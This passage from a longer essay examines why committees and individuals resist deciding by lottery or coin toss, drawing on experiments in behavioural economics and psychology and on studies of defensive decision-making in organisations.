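The usual safeguard is to screen the candidates first. Suppose 10 of 100 applicants would fail badly in the job. A draw among all 100 has a 10 per cent chance of picking one of them. Now suppose reviewers can catch nine of the ten but also wrongly reject 18 of the 90 good applicants. One bad applicant remains among 73, so the chance of picking a bad one falls to about 1.4 per cent. However, the 18 good applicants who were rejected lose their chance of the job.

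In a partial lottery, reviewers screen the candidates and chance picks among some of those who pass. At the British Academy, which funds research in the humanities and social sciences, reviewers judge only whether a proposal is fundable, and a lottery decides among the fundable ones if there is not enough money for all. A draw without screening can pick a candidate whom reviewers would have rejected, which is one reason people worry about fringe winners when a single random ballot decides an election.

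Screening works best if reviewers can recognise the worst candidates even when they can't rank the rest, and there is some evidence that they can. Dushnitsky and colleagues review research in which experts were fairly good at identifying very strong and very weak grant proposals, but much worse at judging those in between. A partial lottery can then use reviewers' judgment for the very strong and very weak proposals and chance for the others. Neither a partial lottery nor selection without one protects against failures that reviewers cannot foresee.

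It is harder to say how strict the screen should be. Dushnitsky and colleagues imagine a body that has to approve five projects out of 100. If reviewers cut the list to seven before the draw, any bias among them has already determined most of the result. If they cut nothing, the body may get five projects it is badly placed to support. This matters particularly to venture capitalists, who often sit on the boards of the companies they invest in and advise them on strategy and hiring, so a company outside their expertise is a worse investment for them than for someone else.

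### Why computers can rely on chance

Computer scientists use randomised procedures even where errors would be serious, because they can often make the chance of error as small as they like. The Miller–Rabin test, for example, checks whether a large number is prime by picking a second number at random and using it in a calculation on the first. A prime always passes, but a composite number (a product of smaller numbers) passes with a probability of at most ¼. Over ten runs with independent random picks, the chance that a composite number passes every time is at most (¼)¹⁰, which is less than one in a million.

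Ten runs are enough because the test can wrongly pass a composite number but never fails a prime, so a single failure proves that the number is composite. If a test can be wrong either way, the computer has to use the majority result. With an error rate of ¼ per run, the majority of eleven runs is still wrong about 3 per cent of the time.

Tossing a coin repeatedly does not help a hiring committee choose between Alice and Carol, because the tosses, unlike runs of a randomised test for prime numbers, give no evidence about which candidate is better. If the committee tossed eleven times and followed the majority, the better candidate would still have an even chance of being chosen. The committee tosses once, acts, and may never find out whether it picked the better candidate.

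A committee can usefully repeat the assessment. Another referee who has not read the earlier letters provides new evidence, although referees who share a prejudice will repeat each other's mistakes. An organisation can also make its first choice small and reversible. Dushnitsky and colleagues describe a strategy called "spray and pray", in which venture capitalists invest at random in many start-ups that meet minimum criteria, then use what they learn to decide which to fund further. A bad draw costs them one small investment, whereas a university that draws badly for a permanent post may pay thirty years of salary.

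### Certainty and gift cards

People may object to a lottery because they value certainty more than they should under standard decision theory. In the best-known demonstration, from 1979, Kahneman and Tversky offered people a certain 3,000 or an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, and 80 per cent took the certain amount. When both probabilities were cut to a quarter, 65 per cent preferred a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of 3,000. Under expected utility theory, dividing both probabilities by four cannot reverse a preference, so the certainty of the 3,000 must have carried extra weight, which Kahneman and Tversky called the certainty effect.

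Appointing a named candidate can feel like the certain option. The committee knows it is getting Alice, though not how she will turn out, whereas before a coin toss it does not even know whom it will appoint. The certainty effect may therefore make a committee less willing to toss a coin, even if the eventual result is equally uncertain either way.

Economists disagree about whether such effects are really about risk. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, asked people to value sure payments split into parts to resemble lotteries, such as 10 per cent of $25 instead of a 10 per cent chance of $25. Participants made much the same errors as with real lotteries, which suggests that the difficulty of the calculation puts people off. Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, reanalysed his data and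 found that the result came from the 75 per cent of participants who had made mistakes on the comprehension questions. Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu*, replied that among the other 25 per cent the pattern disappears in the median but remains in the mean.

In 2006, the economists Uri Gneezy, John List and George Wu found that people would pay $26.10 on average for a $50 bookshop gift card, but that other people would pay only $16.12 for a lottery certain to give them either a $50 or a $100 card. The second group valued the lottery at less than the first group valued its worst possible outcome. The economists called this the uncertainty effect. If it accurately reflected how people regard chance, a committee might prefer the weaker of two candidates to a coin toss between them.

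Many other researchers have replicated the effect, but it depends on how the experimenter describes the lottery. Rydval, Ortmann and colleagues (2009), in *How certain is the uncertainty effect?*, suspected that people had misunderstood the lottery. They put two gift certificates into a bag in front of the participants and asked what they would pay to draw one. In all three tasks, people offered significantly more for the draw than others did for the worse prize. They also describe an experiment by Keren and Willemsen in which only 29 to 43 per cent of people understood a purely verbal description of the lottery, compared with 69 to 87 per cent when the description mentioned a coin or a spinner. The effect seemed to occur only among people who failed the comprehension test.

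Ahler and Sood (2023), in *Is an Uncertain Prospect Less Preferred Than Its Worst Possible Outcome?*, offered people a choice between $25 in cash and an Amazon gift card. When the card was worth $50, 36.5 per cent chose the cash. When the alternative was a lottery between a $50 card and a $100 card, 61.5 per cent did. That share fell to 44.7 per cent when people were told that everyone would get at least a $50 card. In another survey, the effect disappeared when the question said that 50 out of every 100 players would win each card. It also disappeared when Ahler and Sood paid real bonuses, though these were worth a dollar at most.

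Misunderstanding is probably not the whole explanation. In *Direct-Risk-Aversion* (2008), Simonsohn defended the effect as a real distaste for uncertainty, and Rydval and colleagues report that he found it even with clearer instructions, which most people in a follow-up experiment understood. He and Robert Mislavsky later favoured a different explanation in *When Risk is Weird* (2016). They noticed that in these experiments only the risky option came with an odd procedure, such as paying for a coin flip, so they tested odd procedures that involved no risk. People would pay $43.50 for a $50 gift card bought in the normal way, but only $31.64 for a token that they could exchange for the same card. They would pay $37.23 for a token worth either a $50 or a $100 card. The unexplained token lowered what people would pay, and adding risk, along with the chance of a bigger prize, did not lower it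 further.

The effect also depends on how researchers measure preferences. Moon and Nelson (2015), in *The Uncertain Value of Uncertainty*, found it when they asked people to name a price, but not when they asked how much people would enjoy the prize, how long they would wait for it or which option they would choose. The finding on choices conflicts with Ahler and Sood's results from hypothetical questions but agrees with their results from real bonuses.

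The uncertainty effect therefore suggests that people distrust a procedure when nobody has told them why it is there. It is only weak evidence that they find chance itself unbearable. A committee that tosses a coin without explanation may meet the same distrust, and it would help to state the worst possible result of the toss.

### Managers who refuse good bets

Managers do not seem to think about risk in terms of variance. In *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking*, March and Shapira (1987) concluded that executives' decisions have little to do with weighing expected value against variance. The managers they considered were quite insensitive to probability estimates, paid close attention to performance targets, and distinguished sharply between taking risks and gambling. A coin toss looks like gambling, and showing that it adds no variance may do little to change that. In *Debiasing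 the corporation*, a McKinsey Quarterly interview, the economist Richard Thaler describes how to present a risky investment to a chief executive and says, "We wouldn't want to call it a gamble."

Rare failures are especially frightening because people pay almost as much attention to a disaster with a 1 per cent chance as to one with a 10 per cent chance. In a survey of 700 managers, reported in *Risk Taking*, Shapira found that the need to stay in control and avoid particularly dangerous results strongly influenced their choices. However, *Managerial Risk Preferences for Below-Target Returns* found that 71 per cent of 224 managers preferred to take risks when returns were below target and the possible losses were not ruinous. When the researchers introduced ruinous losses for 75 of the managers, 64 per cent switched to avoiding risk.

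In Outlook Business' *Overconfidence Is Extremely Costly* (2017), Thaler recalls teaching 22 executives of a publishing company, each of whom ran a magazine, newspaper or other publication. He asked whether they would make an investment with an even chance of gaining $2 million or losing $1 million. Only three said yes. The chief executive, who was in the room, said he would like all of them to accept.

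The chief executive was right about the arithmetic, provided the investments were independent. Each has an expected gain of $0.5 million, so 22 of them have an expected gain of $11 million. The company loses money overall only if seven or fewer succeed, which happens about 7 per cent of the time. Each executive, however, faces a 50 per cent chance of a loss. The company's chance of a loss would be higher if all the publications depended on the same advertising market, because the investments would tend to fail together.

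People often overlook how much repetition reduces risk. In 1963 the economist Paul Samuelson offered a colleague an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. Together, the hundred bets have an expected gain of $5,000 and about a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing any money (Rabin and Bazerman mistakenly give 1 in 700). Rabin and Bazerman also describe an experiment in which Shlomo Benartzi and Thaler offered students 150 favourable gambles with a 1 in 300 chance of an overall loss. Only 49 per cent accepted, and on average the students put the chance of a loss at one in four. When Benartzi and Thaler showed them a picture of the possible results, 90 per cent accepted.

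*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) attributes organisations' excessive caution to their habit of treating each decision as unique. McKinsey's *Overcoming a bias against risk* adds that companies are about as cautious with small investments as with large ones, although only the large ones could put them in financial distress. But Brandl and colleagues note that a group that seldom votes cannot rely on the law of large numbers, so risk-averse voters may reasonably prefer a sure outcome. A university that makes hundreds of appointments can absorb an unlucky one much more easily than a small charity can absorb an unlucky choice of director.

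The executives in Thaler's story may also have understood the odds. One of them explained that if his investment worked, he might get a pat on the back and perhaps a small bonus, but if it failed, he could lose his job. The company can offset losses with gains across all 22 investments, but each executive answers only for his own. An investment with a positive expected value for the company may therefore have a negative one for the executive responsible for it.

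Hindsight makes the decision-maker's position worse. Thaler describes chief executives who approve a gamble and, when it fails years later, remember having disliked it from the start. Rabin and Bazerman give the example of a $100,000 investment with a 20 per cent chance of returning $1 million. Its expected profit is $100,000, but it fails four times out of five, so a firm that judges managers by results will usually punish the manager who made it. Rabin and Bazerman recommend rewarding such decisions even when they turn out badly. Thaler advises managers to write down their goals and assumptions beforehand and get their superiors to agree to them.

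A committee chair who proposes a coin toss is in much the same position as the executive. People will remember who suggested the toss if the appointment goes badly, but won't credit the toss if it goes well. Dushnitsky and colleagues are more optimistic, and argue that an openly random stage gives people a "licence to fail" because it acknowledges in advance that luck will play a part. That licence helps only if whoever judges the failure also accepts that the draw was reasonable, and Luce and Raiffa's military commander could not expect a congressional inquiry to accept that.

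## What do experiments show about people's dislike of coin tosses?

Most people reject a coin toss for an important decision, even when they think the reasons for each option are equally strong. In ten experiments with Dutch students, Keren and Teigen tested how far this dislike extends. In the first experiment, a 69-year-old woman and a 32-year-old man arrive at a small hospital after a car crash. Both will die without intensive care, and only one unit is free. One doctor wants to save the woman because the man caused the crash, and another wants to save the man because he has longer to live. A third thinks the two arguments are equally strong.

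Keren and Teigen asked 61 students which doctor they agreed with, and 59 per cent sided with the third, who considered the arguments equal. They told another 58 students that this doctor recommended a coin toss and asked what the hospital should do. Only 17 per cent chose the toss. No student answered both questions, but if the two groups were alike, at least four in ten students would have considered the arguments equal and still rejected a coin toss.

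A second story, about a hospital with one kidney for two patients, produced a similar gap. Robert, aged 57, had an 85 per cent chance of a successful transplant. John, aged 50, had a 75 per cent chance but would live longer if the operation worked. The gap shrank when less was at stake.

| Decision | Judged the two sides equal | Chose the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Which crash victim to save | 59% | 17% |
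| Which patient gets the kidney | 53% | 26% |
| Whose name comes first on an article | 42% | 30% |
| Whether to go to a play or a concert | 42% | 52% |

In the third case, one author had the idea for the article and the other did most of the writing. The difference of 12 percentage points is too small to be statistically significant in groups of about 60. For the evening out, more students chose the coin than thought the arguments equal, though this difference was not significant either. The results fit the distinction between indifference and indeterminacy that Keren and Teigen take from Elster. People who are indifferent do not much care what happens, so they may be happy to toss a coin. In a case of indeterminacy, the choice matters a great deal but the known reasons favour neither side, and most people would still rather choose than toss.

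People can also judge two arguments equal and still prefer one outcome. A student might think the doctors' arguments equally good but lean towards saving the younger patient. She could then refuse the coin toss without contradicting herself, so the gap may partly reflect preferences that people find hard to justify.

### Deadlock and wording

People may refuse a coin because they hope a better reason will turn up. To test this, Keren and Teigen repeated the crash story with small changes. In the plain version, 23 per cent chose the coin. When the first two doctors were adamant and clearly would not persuade each other, 48 per cent did. When the third doctor instead asked whether there was any better method than chance, 40 per cent did. Stressing the deadlock roughly doubled support for the coin, but more than half the students still refused it in both altered versions. Similarly, the Prince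 Edward supervisors agreed to toss only after a second tied vote had shown that nobody would give way.

Making the two patients alike had less effect. Keren and Teigen replaced them with two middle-aged women and left out who had caused the crash, so that the story gave no reason to prefer either. Students who read this version first rated the coin's acceptability at 3.0 on a scale from 0 to 10, about the same as the 3.3 that others gave it in the original story. The ratings differed much only when students could compare the two stories. Those who had already read the original gave the coin 5.5 for the two similar women, and those who read the stories in the opposite order gave it only 1.7 for the original. Without a comparison, people do not seem to notice that a case gives them no reason to prefer either option. A hiring committee usually considers one tied pair of candidates at a time,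 so it has no such comparison.

Wording made a larger difference. In another version of the crash story, 30 per cent of students offered the option to "toss a coin" chose it, compared with 67 per cent for "use a random device" and 78 per cent for giving the two victims "an equal chance". A fourth group judged the arguments, and 67 per cent found them equally strong. The gap between judgment and choice therefore disappeared when the option didn't mention a coin. Keren and Teigen suggest that people focus on a procedure's purpose when it is described abstractly, but on the act and its drawbacks when it is described concretely.

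People do not seem to find the coin especially bad as a random device. In a further experiment, students ranked four methods for doctors who had already decided to choose at random. Tossing a coin was the first choice of 35 per cent, followed by letting a nurse decide (29 per cent), picking a room number (22 per cent) and having a nurse draw a name blindly (14 per cent). Students also ranked the coin first more often than any other method for fairness and for randomness. Keren and Teigen conclude that people resist any concrete method of randomising. That may go too far, because the experiment on wording tested only one concrete device, and the ranking experiment did not let students reject chance altogether.

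### Is it the risk that people dislike?

Keren and Teigen thought a coin toss might seem less callous if it decided only which patient got the better chance of survival. In the original crash story, the patient who does not get the unit dies. They gave 45 students a version with two units, a new one that offers an 80 per cent chance of survival and a 25-year-old one that offers 40 per cent. Of these students, 29 per cent chose the coin, compared with 31 per cent of another 45 who read the original.

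If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, a coin toss in the original story gives each patient's fate a variance of ¼ × 1² = 0.25, whereas the doctors' choice makes it certain. With two units, each patient's fate is uncertain even without the coin, which adds only ¼ × (0.8 − 0.4)² = 0.04. Anyone who objected to the added variance should therefore have found the coin much more acceptable in the second version. The certainty effect leads to the same prediction, since the doctors can no longer save either patient for certain. The students' choices did not change in this way, though with only 45 in each group the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of 10 or 15 percentage points.

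Another reason to doubt that risk explains the refusals is that tossing a coin doesn't make the number of survivors more uncertain. In the original story, exactly one patient survives whether the doctors choose or toss. With two units, the expected number of survivors is 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2, and the variance is the same whoever gets the new unit. A student who cared only about how many people lived would therefore have had no reason to reject the coin as risky.

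In the kidney story, tossing a coin is safer than giving the kidney to John. The transplant has an 80 per cent chance of success if a coin decides, against 75 per cent if John gets the kidney, and the variance is also lower (0.16 against 0.19). Yet slightly more students chose John (29 per cent) than the coin (26 per cent). Those who chose John cannot have been picking the option with the surest result, though some were presumably thinking of the extra years he might live.

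So people can reject a coin toss that adds little or no risk. This doesn't show that they are indifferent to variance, because no student had to choose between a safe option and a riskier one with a better expected result. The stories also don't test the fear of low-probability failures, since a death is likely whatever the doctors do. Keren and Teigen explain the result with two units differently. They think matters of life and death involve "protected values", which people treat as absolute and refuse to trade off, even when only probabilities are at stake.

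### Equal chances and fair procedures

People may agree that a coin toss gives everyone the same chance and still think it an unfair way to decide. Keren and Teigen asked people about fairness in the crash story. In one group, 76 per cent judged the arguments for the two victims equally fair, but in another only 36 per cent thought that tossing a coin was the fairest action. Keren and Teigen distinguish a fair distribution of chances, which the coin provides, from a fair procedure, which for most people seems to require reasons.

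They also mention an unpublished experiment in which a doctor cannot decide between two treatments for a single cancer patient and tosses a coin. Participants strongly disliked this too, although there was no second patient to treat unfairly.

A coin toss becomes more acceptable when the person deciding may be biased. In a version of the kidney story, students rated the coin toss 3.73 out of 10 on average when the doctor knew neither patient. The rating rose to about 5.5 when the doctor was distantly related to one of them. People seem to value a coin more for keeping out bad reasons than for replacing good ones. Even so, students rated giving the kidney to the doctor's relative at about 6, so they did not think the family connection ruled out deciding without a coin.

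Evidence from Switzerland suggests that the general public also cares about procedure. Oberholzer-Gee, Bohnet and Frey (1997), in *Fairness and competence in democratic decisions*, studied how people thought the country should choose sites for nuclear waste. Keren and Teigen report that only 26 per cent of the study's large representative sample found a lottery acceptable. Negotiation, a decision by foreign experts and the existing procedure, which required parliament's approval, were all more popular.

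This is an imperfect test of attitudes to chance, because sites differ in safety and cost, and a lottery among all of them could pick a bad one. Oberholzer-Gee and colleagues found that people accept lotteries only among efficient options, which would mean screening the sites before the draw. A repository is also a burden, and people are less willing to draw lots for losses than for gains. In later studies of the same problem, Krütli, Stauffacher and colleagues asked people to rank imaginary accounts of how Switzerland might select a site. People ranked accounts with a fair process highest, and the distribution of the burden mattered little. If this holds more widely, giving each region an equal chance may win a lottery few supporters.

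### When two prediction models disagree

Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, found a similar dislike of chance in decisions made by computer. They surveyed people about statistical models that predict, for example, whether a scan shows a tumour or whether the tax authorities should audit someone. Two models can agree with human experts equally often overall and still disagree about a particular person. Some philosophers have argued that the fairest response is to choose the outcome at random.

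The survey used answers from 358 American adults. Each respondent read about one of eight uses of such models, then picked a remedy for a disagreement from each of eight pairs. Respondents chose a human expert in 80 per cent of the pairs that included one, but a random outcome in only 28 per cent of the pairs that included that option. The only remedy about as unpopular was automatically giving the person affected the undesirable outcome.

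It is easy to see why people favoured the human expert, who might know something that the models do not. A better comparison for a random outcome is keeping the first model's answer despite the disagreement. People disliked this too, but significantly less. Yet when two equally accurate models disagree on a yes-or-no question, each is right half the time, so a fair coin would be right as often as the first model. Meyer and colleagues point out that someone who meets such a system only once could not predict the result in either case. They suggest that people may think a fixed model more accountable, or may imagine meeting the system repeatedly.

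The dislike varied with the type of decision. Before showing people the list of remedies, Meyer and colleagues asked them how they would resolve the disagreement. Many suggested chance for airline seat upgrades, and a few did for tax audits. When people later chose between pairs, a random outcome was about 11 percentage points more popular for decisions that gave out rewards than for those that imposed penalties. Most people who read about tumours, health plans or employees on probation wanted a human to decide.

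### Asking people about their own decisions

Jaffé, Douneva and Greifeneder (2020), in *Solve the dilemma by spinning a penny?*, asked people about decisions they were really facing. Their four studies, with 1,135 participants in total, considered a second use of a coin, in which a person tosses it, discovers what she wants by noticing whether the result pleases or disappoints her, and then decides for herself.

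In the first study, 46 per cent of 461 people from a German online panel had at some point tossed a coin to make a decision. Most of them had felt something on seeing the result, and 65 per cent had suddenly known what they wanted. In their most recent toss, 55 per cent had followed the coin, 24 per cent had done the opposite, and the rest had made no decision. About half of those who had tossed a coin before would do so in future, compared with 6 per cent of those who never had. People who were willing said they would use a coin late in the decision process, for easy decisions, and mainly when nobody else would be affected.

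Jaffé and colleagues asked people to describe a difficult upcoming choice and encouraged some of them to toss a virtual coin. They explained that participants would still make the decision themselves. Even so, 57 per cent of 106 Swiss students and 71 per cent of 177 German adults did not want to use the coin. Among the students, 45 per cent refused when the decision affected only themselves, compared with 71 per cent when it affected others. Fear of an unwelcome result cannot easily explain these refusals, because participants could ignore it.

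All the participants saw the toss anyway, including those who had refused, and about seven in ten reported immediate satisfaction, relief or disappointment. Many people who say they are undecided may therefore have a preference they have not yet recognised. Tossing a coin could be useful to them, but following the result would be a mistake if it went against that preference.

The last study compared imaginary decisions with real ones. Its 126 participants put their likelihood of tossing a coin to help choose between two hotels, restaurants, films and so on at 32 per cent on average. For a real decision they had to make soon, their average willingness to use any random aid was 17 per cent. The difference remained when Jaffé and colleagues counted only real decisions about similar subjects, though these may still have mattered more to people than the imaginary ones. Answers to imaginary cases,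 including the hospital stories, may therefore understate how much people dislike using chance in practice.

### People who choose chance

Other studies have found people choosing chance when they could easily have avoided it. In *Flipping a Coin*, Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker (2014) let Berlin students choose either a €14 Starbucks voucher with a €10 Amazon voucher or a €19 Starbucks voucher. One group of 69 students chose twice, knowing that the first choice had a 60 per cent chance of counting and the second a 40 per cent chance. Anyone with a preference should pick the same prize both times, but 28 per cent picked each prize once, leaving chance to decide which one they received.

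Some of the students who chose a different prize the second time may have been careless or nearly indifferent, but the pattern of choices suggests that others switched deliberately. In a separate group that chose only once, 81 per cent took the pair of vouchers. In the group that chose twice, only 64 per cent took it the second time. If random slips alone explained the switching, these figures should have been about the same. Instead, students tended to put the more popular prize first, where it had the better odds, and then give the other a smaller chance.

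In a second experiment, the prizes were a €19 Amazon voucher and a €19 Starbucks voucher. Again 28 per cent of students made contradictory choices. When Dwenger and colleagues instead offered another group four explicit options, two certain prizes and two lotteries, 53 per cent took a lottery. A student who did not care which voucher she got and ticked a box at random would also have chosen a lottery half the time. The experiment therefore shows that students had little objection to chance when the prizes were about equally good, but it is weaker evidence that most of them wanted it.

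Dwenger and colleagues found similar behaviour in applications to German universities. A central office allocated places in medicine and several other subjects through a sequence of procedures, and applicants could rank universities differently for each. Applicants who put different universities first on different lists left the choice between them partly to the system. Among 224,016 first-time applicants, 64 per cent submitted lists that differed in some way.

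Many applicants who submitted contradictory lists had tactical reasons, such as leaving out a university that was sure to reject them in the first procedure. Others could safely ignore one of the lists because it was unlikely to affect them. Dwenger and colleagues removed all such cases, and 14 per cent of the remaining 8,508 applicants still contradicted themselves. Taking one of the lists as an applicant's true preference, they calculated that in the first three of the seven application rounds, 66 per cent of those with contradictory lists got their first choice, but 87 per cent could have got it by submitting the same list twice.

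Dwenger and colleagues attribute this to "responsibility aversion", a willingness to accept a worse expected result in return for less regret, much as in Shao's argument for coin tosses. But they admit they cannot rule out that applicants' mistaken beliefs about a complicated admissions system explain the choices, and no applicant asked for a coin toss. The published version, *Flipping a coin* (Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker, 2018), describes the applicants' choices only as consistent with coin flipping.

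The economist Steven Levitt let people toss a coin over decisions with much larger stakes. In January 2013 he opened a website for people struggling with a decision (Levitt 2020, *Heads or Tails*). They chose a question, predicted what they would do, and tossed a virtual coin. He analysed 22,511 tosses, including 2,186 about leaving a job and 1,686 about ending a relationship. More than half of the users asked for the best of three tosses, although this does not change the odds.

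Two months after the coin toss in Levitt's study, 63 per cent of survey respondents had done what it indicated, compared with the roughly 50 per cent expected if the toss had made no difference. For important decisions the figure was 56 per cent, so the coin had less influence, but some people apparently did let it settle whether they would leave a job or a partner. Levitt suggests that giving up control may have spared them regret.

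Levitt also found that, on important questions, people whose coin toss came up in favour of a change were happier six months later than those whose toss came up against it. If the two options had been equally good, the result of the toss should have made no difference on average. Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about big changes. A coin toss could therefore correct this bias in someone who keeps putting off a change, though always making the change when in doubt would correct it more reliably.

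These participants were unusual, however. According to *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2016), the working-paper version, they tended to be young, male and highly educated, and most had come through media connected with Freakonomics, Levitt's popular economics project. The website had about 165,000 visitors but recorded only about 23,500 tosses, or one for every seven visitors. Using reports from friends and relatives, Levitt also found that about 86 per cent of participants who had followed the toss answered the survey after two months, compared with 80 per cent of those who had not. He therefore regards his estimate of the coin's influence as an upper bound.

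### Why the results differ

The two groups of studies differ more in emphasis than in results, which are compatible if most people avoid chance and a sizeable minority sometimes welcome it. In the kidney story, 26 per cent of students chose the coin, and in the voucher experiments 28 per cent made contradictory choices. Keren and Teigen emphasise the majority who refuse to use chance even when the arguments are equal, while Dwenger and colleagues emphasise the minority who use it, because under expected utility theory nobody with a preference should do so.

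The decisions also differed. A voucher is a small prize for oneself, and nobody will ask a student why she chose it. The hospital stories involve a stranger's death, and a doctor who tossed a coin might have to explain it to the family. These differences fit the students' greater willingness to toss a coin for an evening out. They also fit what Jaffé and colleagues found, that more people refuse a coin toss when a decision affects others.

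Wording may explain some of the remaining difference between these results. The explicit lotteries in the voucher experiment gave a stated probability for each prize, which the instructions explained in terms of draws from an urn. An urn is closer to the "random device" that 67 per cent of students accepted in the crash story than to the coin that only 30 per cent accepted. University applicants did not have to think of themselves as using chance at all.

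It may also matter who tosses the coin. Keren and Teigen describe a 1994 experiment by Beattie and colleagues in which people imagined having to give a valuable piano to one of two sisters. About 63 per cent preferred to have someone they knew toss a coin, while 29 per cent wanted to choose for themselves. The stakes were lower than in the hospital stories, and participants could also leave the toss to someone else. In the hospital stories, whoever rejects both patients' claims to priority has to toss the coin and live with the result.

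Even people who study the subject may hesitate to toss a coin. One of the researchers who ran the ten experiments agreed with a colleague to toss a coin to decide the order of their names on an article. They asked a third colleague to toss it, but she knew both of them well and was reluctant. Eventually she had a fourth person decide which author would be heads, so that she would not be solely responsible for the result.

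People are sometimes willing to leave decisions about others to chance. Jaffé and colleagues cite research suggesting that people may prefer chance when they have to give a reward to only one of two equally deserving people. Dwenger and colleagues cite another experiment in which people chose lotteries in imaginary decisions for others and said they felt less responsible for the results. A wish to avoid responsibility could therefore lead people to use a coin, because it may relieve them of blame for choosing between two people, or to reject it, because they may be blamed for using it.

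### From individuals to committees

None of these studies observed a committee making a decision. The hospital stories were imaginary, and the students who took part would never have to defend their answers to a patient's family. In the studies of real choices, individuals decided mostly about their own lives. The Swiss survey asked the public what they would accept, which is useful to a government choosing a site but does not show how its officials would behave.

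Committees have some features that made coin tosses more acceptable in the experiments. Their members often disagree openly, and one of them may be a friend or former supervisor of a candidate. But committees also usually make important decisions for other people, and often have to explain them afterwards. Nobody has measured how these influences combine. Members could encourage each other to admit that they have no reason to prefer one candidate over another, or each could privately accept a coin toss but stay silent for fear that the others might think it frivolous.

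The results on wording suggest that more members would agree if the chair proposed giving Alice and Carol an equal chance at the job than if she proposed tossing a coin for it. They might still object when she explained how she meant to choose between them.

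## Why do organisations want reasons and someone to answer for a decision?

According to Elster, people want a reason to be the direct cause of what they choose. A hiring committee may have an excellent reason for tossing a coin between Alice and Carol, but this doesn't satisfy its members, because the reason leads only to the toss and the way the coin lands determines that Carol is chosen. Elster writes that "we prefer the rituals of reason" to accepting reason's limits.

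One such ritual is to invent a reason. Elster cites the historian Keith Thomas, who observed that industrial firms often have to plan investments whose results nobody can foresee, and sometimes justify them with barely relevant statistics. Elster also suspects that Bayesian decision theory appeals to people partly because it lets them reach a definite answer when they know almost nothing.

People also want the reason to be decisive, perhaps because they are more likely to regret a close decision. Psychologists have found that after a close choice, people rearrange the arguments so that the option they chose looks clearly better than the others. They may also do this before choosing, by looking for a way of seeing the decision that puts one option clearly ahead, then adopting it just long enough to choose. For example, a hiring committee with two closely matched candidates might decide late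 in its discussion that teaching experience matters most.

If no decisive reason turns up, people keep looking. Elster describes an experiment by Amos Tversky in which people read about two flats that differed in price and distance from campus. They could take one or look at others, at the risk of losing both. One group saw two good flats, one cheaper and the other closer. Another group saw two poorer flats, one of which was both cheaper and closer. More people kept looking in the first group, even though their flats were better. Apparently they cared more about avoiding a hard choice than about getting a good flat.

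### When another meeting costs too much

Suppose Alice and Carol are competing for a one-year teaching post. The committee thinks that one of them would be worth £4,000 more to the department than the other, but has no idea which. If it tosses a coin, it will choose the better candidate half the time and lose £2,000 on average compared with a perfect choice. Further inquiry therefore can't be worth more than £2,000. If five members each spend eight hours on another round of interviews, and their time costs £60 an hour, the round costs £2,400. The department loses money even if the interviews always identify the better candidate. If they identify her 70 per cent of the time, they are worth only (0.7 − 0.5) × £4,000 = £800.

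The answer changes when more is at stake. If the difference between candidates for a permanent post were £100,000, the same imperfect interviews would be worth £20,000. Elster's criticism therefore applies mainly to searches for small differences and to searches that do harm while they last, as he thinks custody disputes do to children. A committee seldom knows in advance how large the difference is, so its members can nearly always justify another meeting.

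A long search for a reason can also produce one that has little to do with merit. Suppose the committee compares the candidates on one criterion after another and stops at the first clear difference. If each comparison has a 30 per cent chance of showing a clear difference by luck, the chance of finding a reason within five comparisons is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. If luck is equally likely to favour either candidate, the choice is as random as a coin toss, but the committee will still record a reason in its minutes, such as the winner's better sample lecture.

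### Who gets the blame

A reason also protects whoever made the decision. If the chair appoints Alice because of her references and she does badly, he can produce the references, but if he chooses Carol by tossing a coin and she does equally badly, he can only explain why he tossed it. Elster thinks that a self-interested commander who foresees an inquiry should choose the fixed plan with the least bad worst case rather than randomise, even if he knows it may not be the best plan against this enemy.

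Research on public officials suggests that self-protection is a common motive. In *C. Y. A* ("cover your ass"), Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018) call a decision defensive if a manager passes over the option she thinks best for the organisation and picks one that protects her from bad consequences. They asked 950 managers in a large German public administration how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component, and the average answer was 2.5. Eighty per cent admitted to at least one such decision, and 17 per cent said that at least half of their decisions were defensive.

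Of the 298 usable examples that managers gave, 35 per cent involved avoiding a conflict and 19 per cent involved giving in to superiors. One manager was fairly confident that an outside applicant would do a job better but, under pressure from superiors, gave it to an internal applicant. Another kept a senior colleague whom he expected to harm the team, to avoid a confrontation. Parts of the team's services then stalled for 16 months.

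These figures depend on what managers were willing to admit. They are probably too low, because each level of the hierarchy had to pass the invitation down to the next, and managers who feared the answers may not have done so. Defensive decisions were less common in teams that tried to learn from failures instead of looking for a culprit, but a survey cannot establish which caused which. In an experiment reported in *Coping with uncertainty* (Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues, 2025), 315 managers responded to imaginary scenarios. They decided more defensively when people in the team did not feel safe taking risks with one another and the leader also seemed inauthentic. A first estimate put the cost of opportunities missed through defensive decisions at 10.8 per cent of the organisation's annual revenue.

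Neither study covered lotteries, but a manager who will hire the weaker applicant to avoid a quarrel is unlikely to defend a coin toss. Defensive decisions are not always cautious, though. Artinger and colleagues give the example of an investor who buys something he considers overpriced because everyone else is buying it. If the price falls, many others will have made the same mistake. A chair who tosses a coin lacks that protection because hardly any other committees do it. If most universities drew lots between finalists, a chair who refused to do so might feel more exposed to blame.

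### Procedures that look rational

Outsiders often judge an organisation by its procedures because they cannot easily judge its results. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt the offices, plans and evaluations that their society regards as rational, whether or not these improve the work. This gives them legitimacy, which helps them attract money and support. If the official procedure would get in the way of the work, they let everyday practice depart from it and avoid inspecting either too closely.

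A university that scores candidates out of 100 can show the score sheets to an auditor or a disappointed applicant, even if the scores predict nothing. Artinger and colleagues describe managers who hire consultants after making up their minds, so that someone else can take the blame. Dushnitsky and colleagues call deference to experts a "decision ritual" and argue that it survives partly because expertise confers legitimacy, even when the experts disagree and nobody could have enough information.

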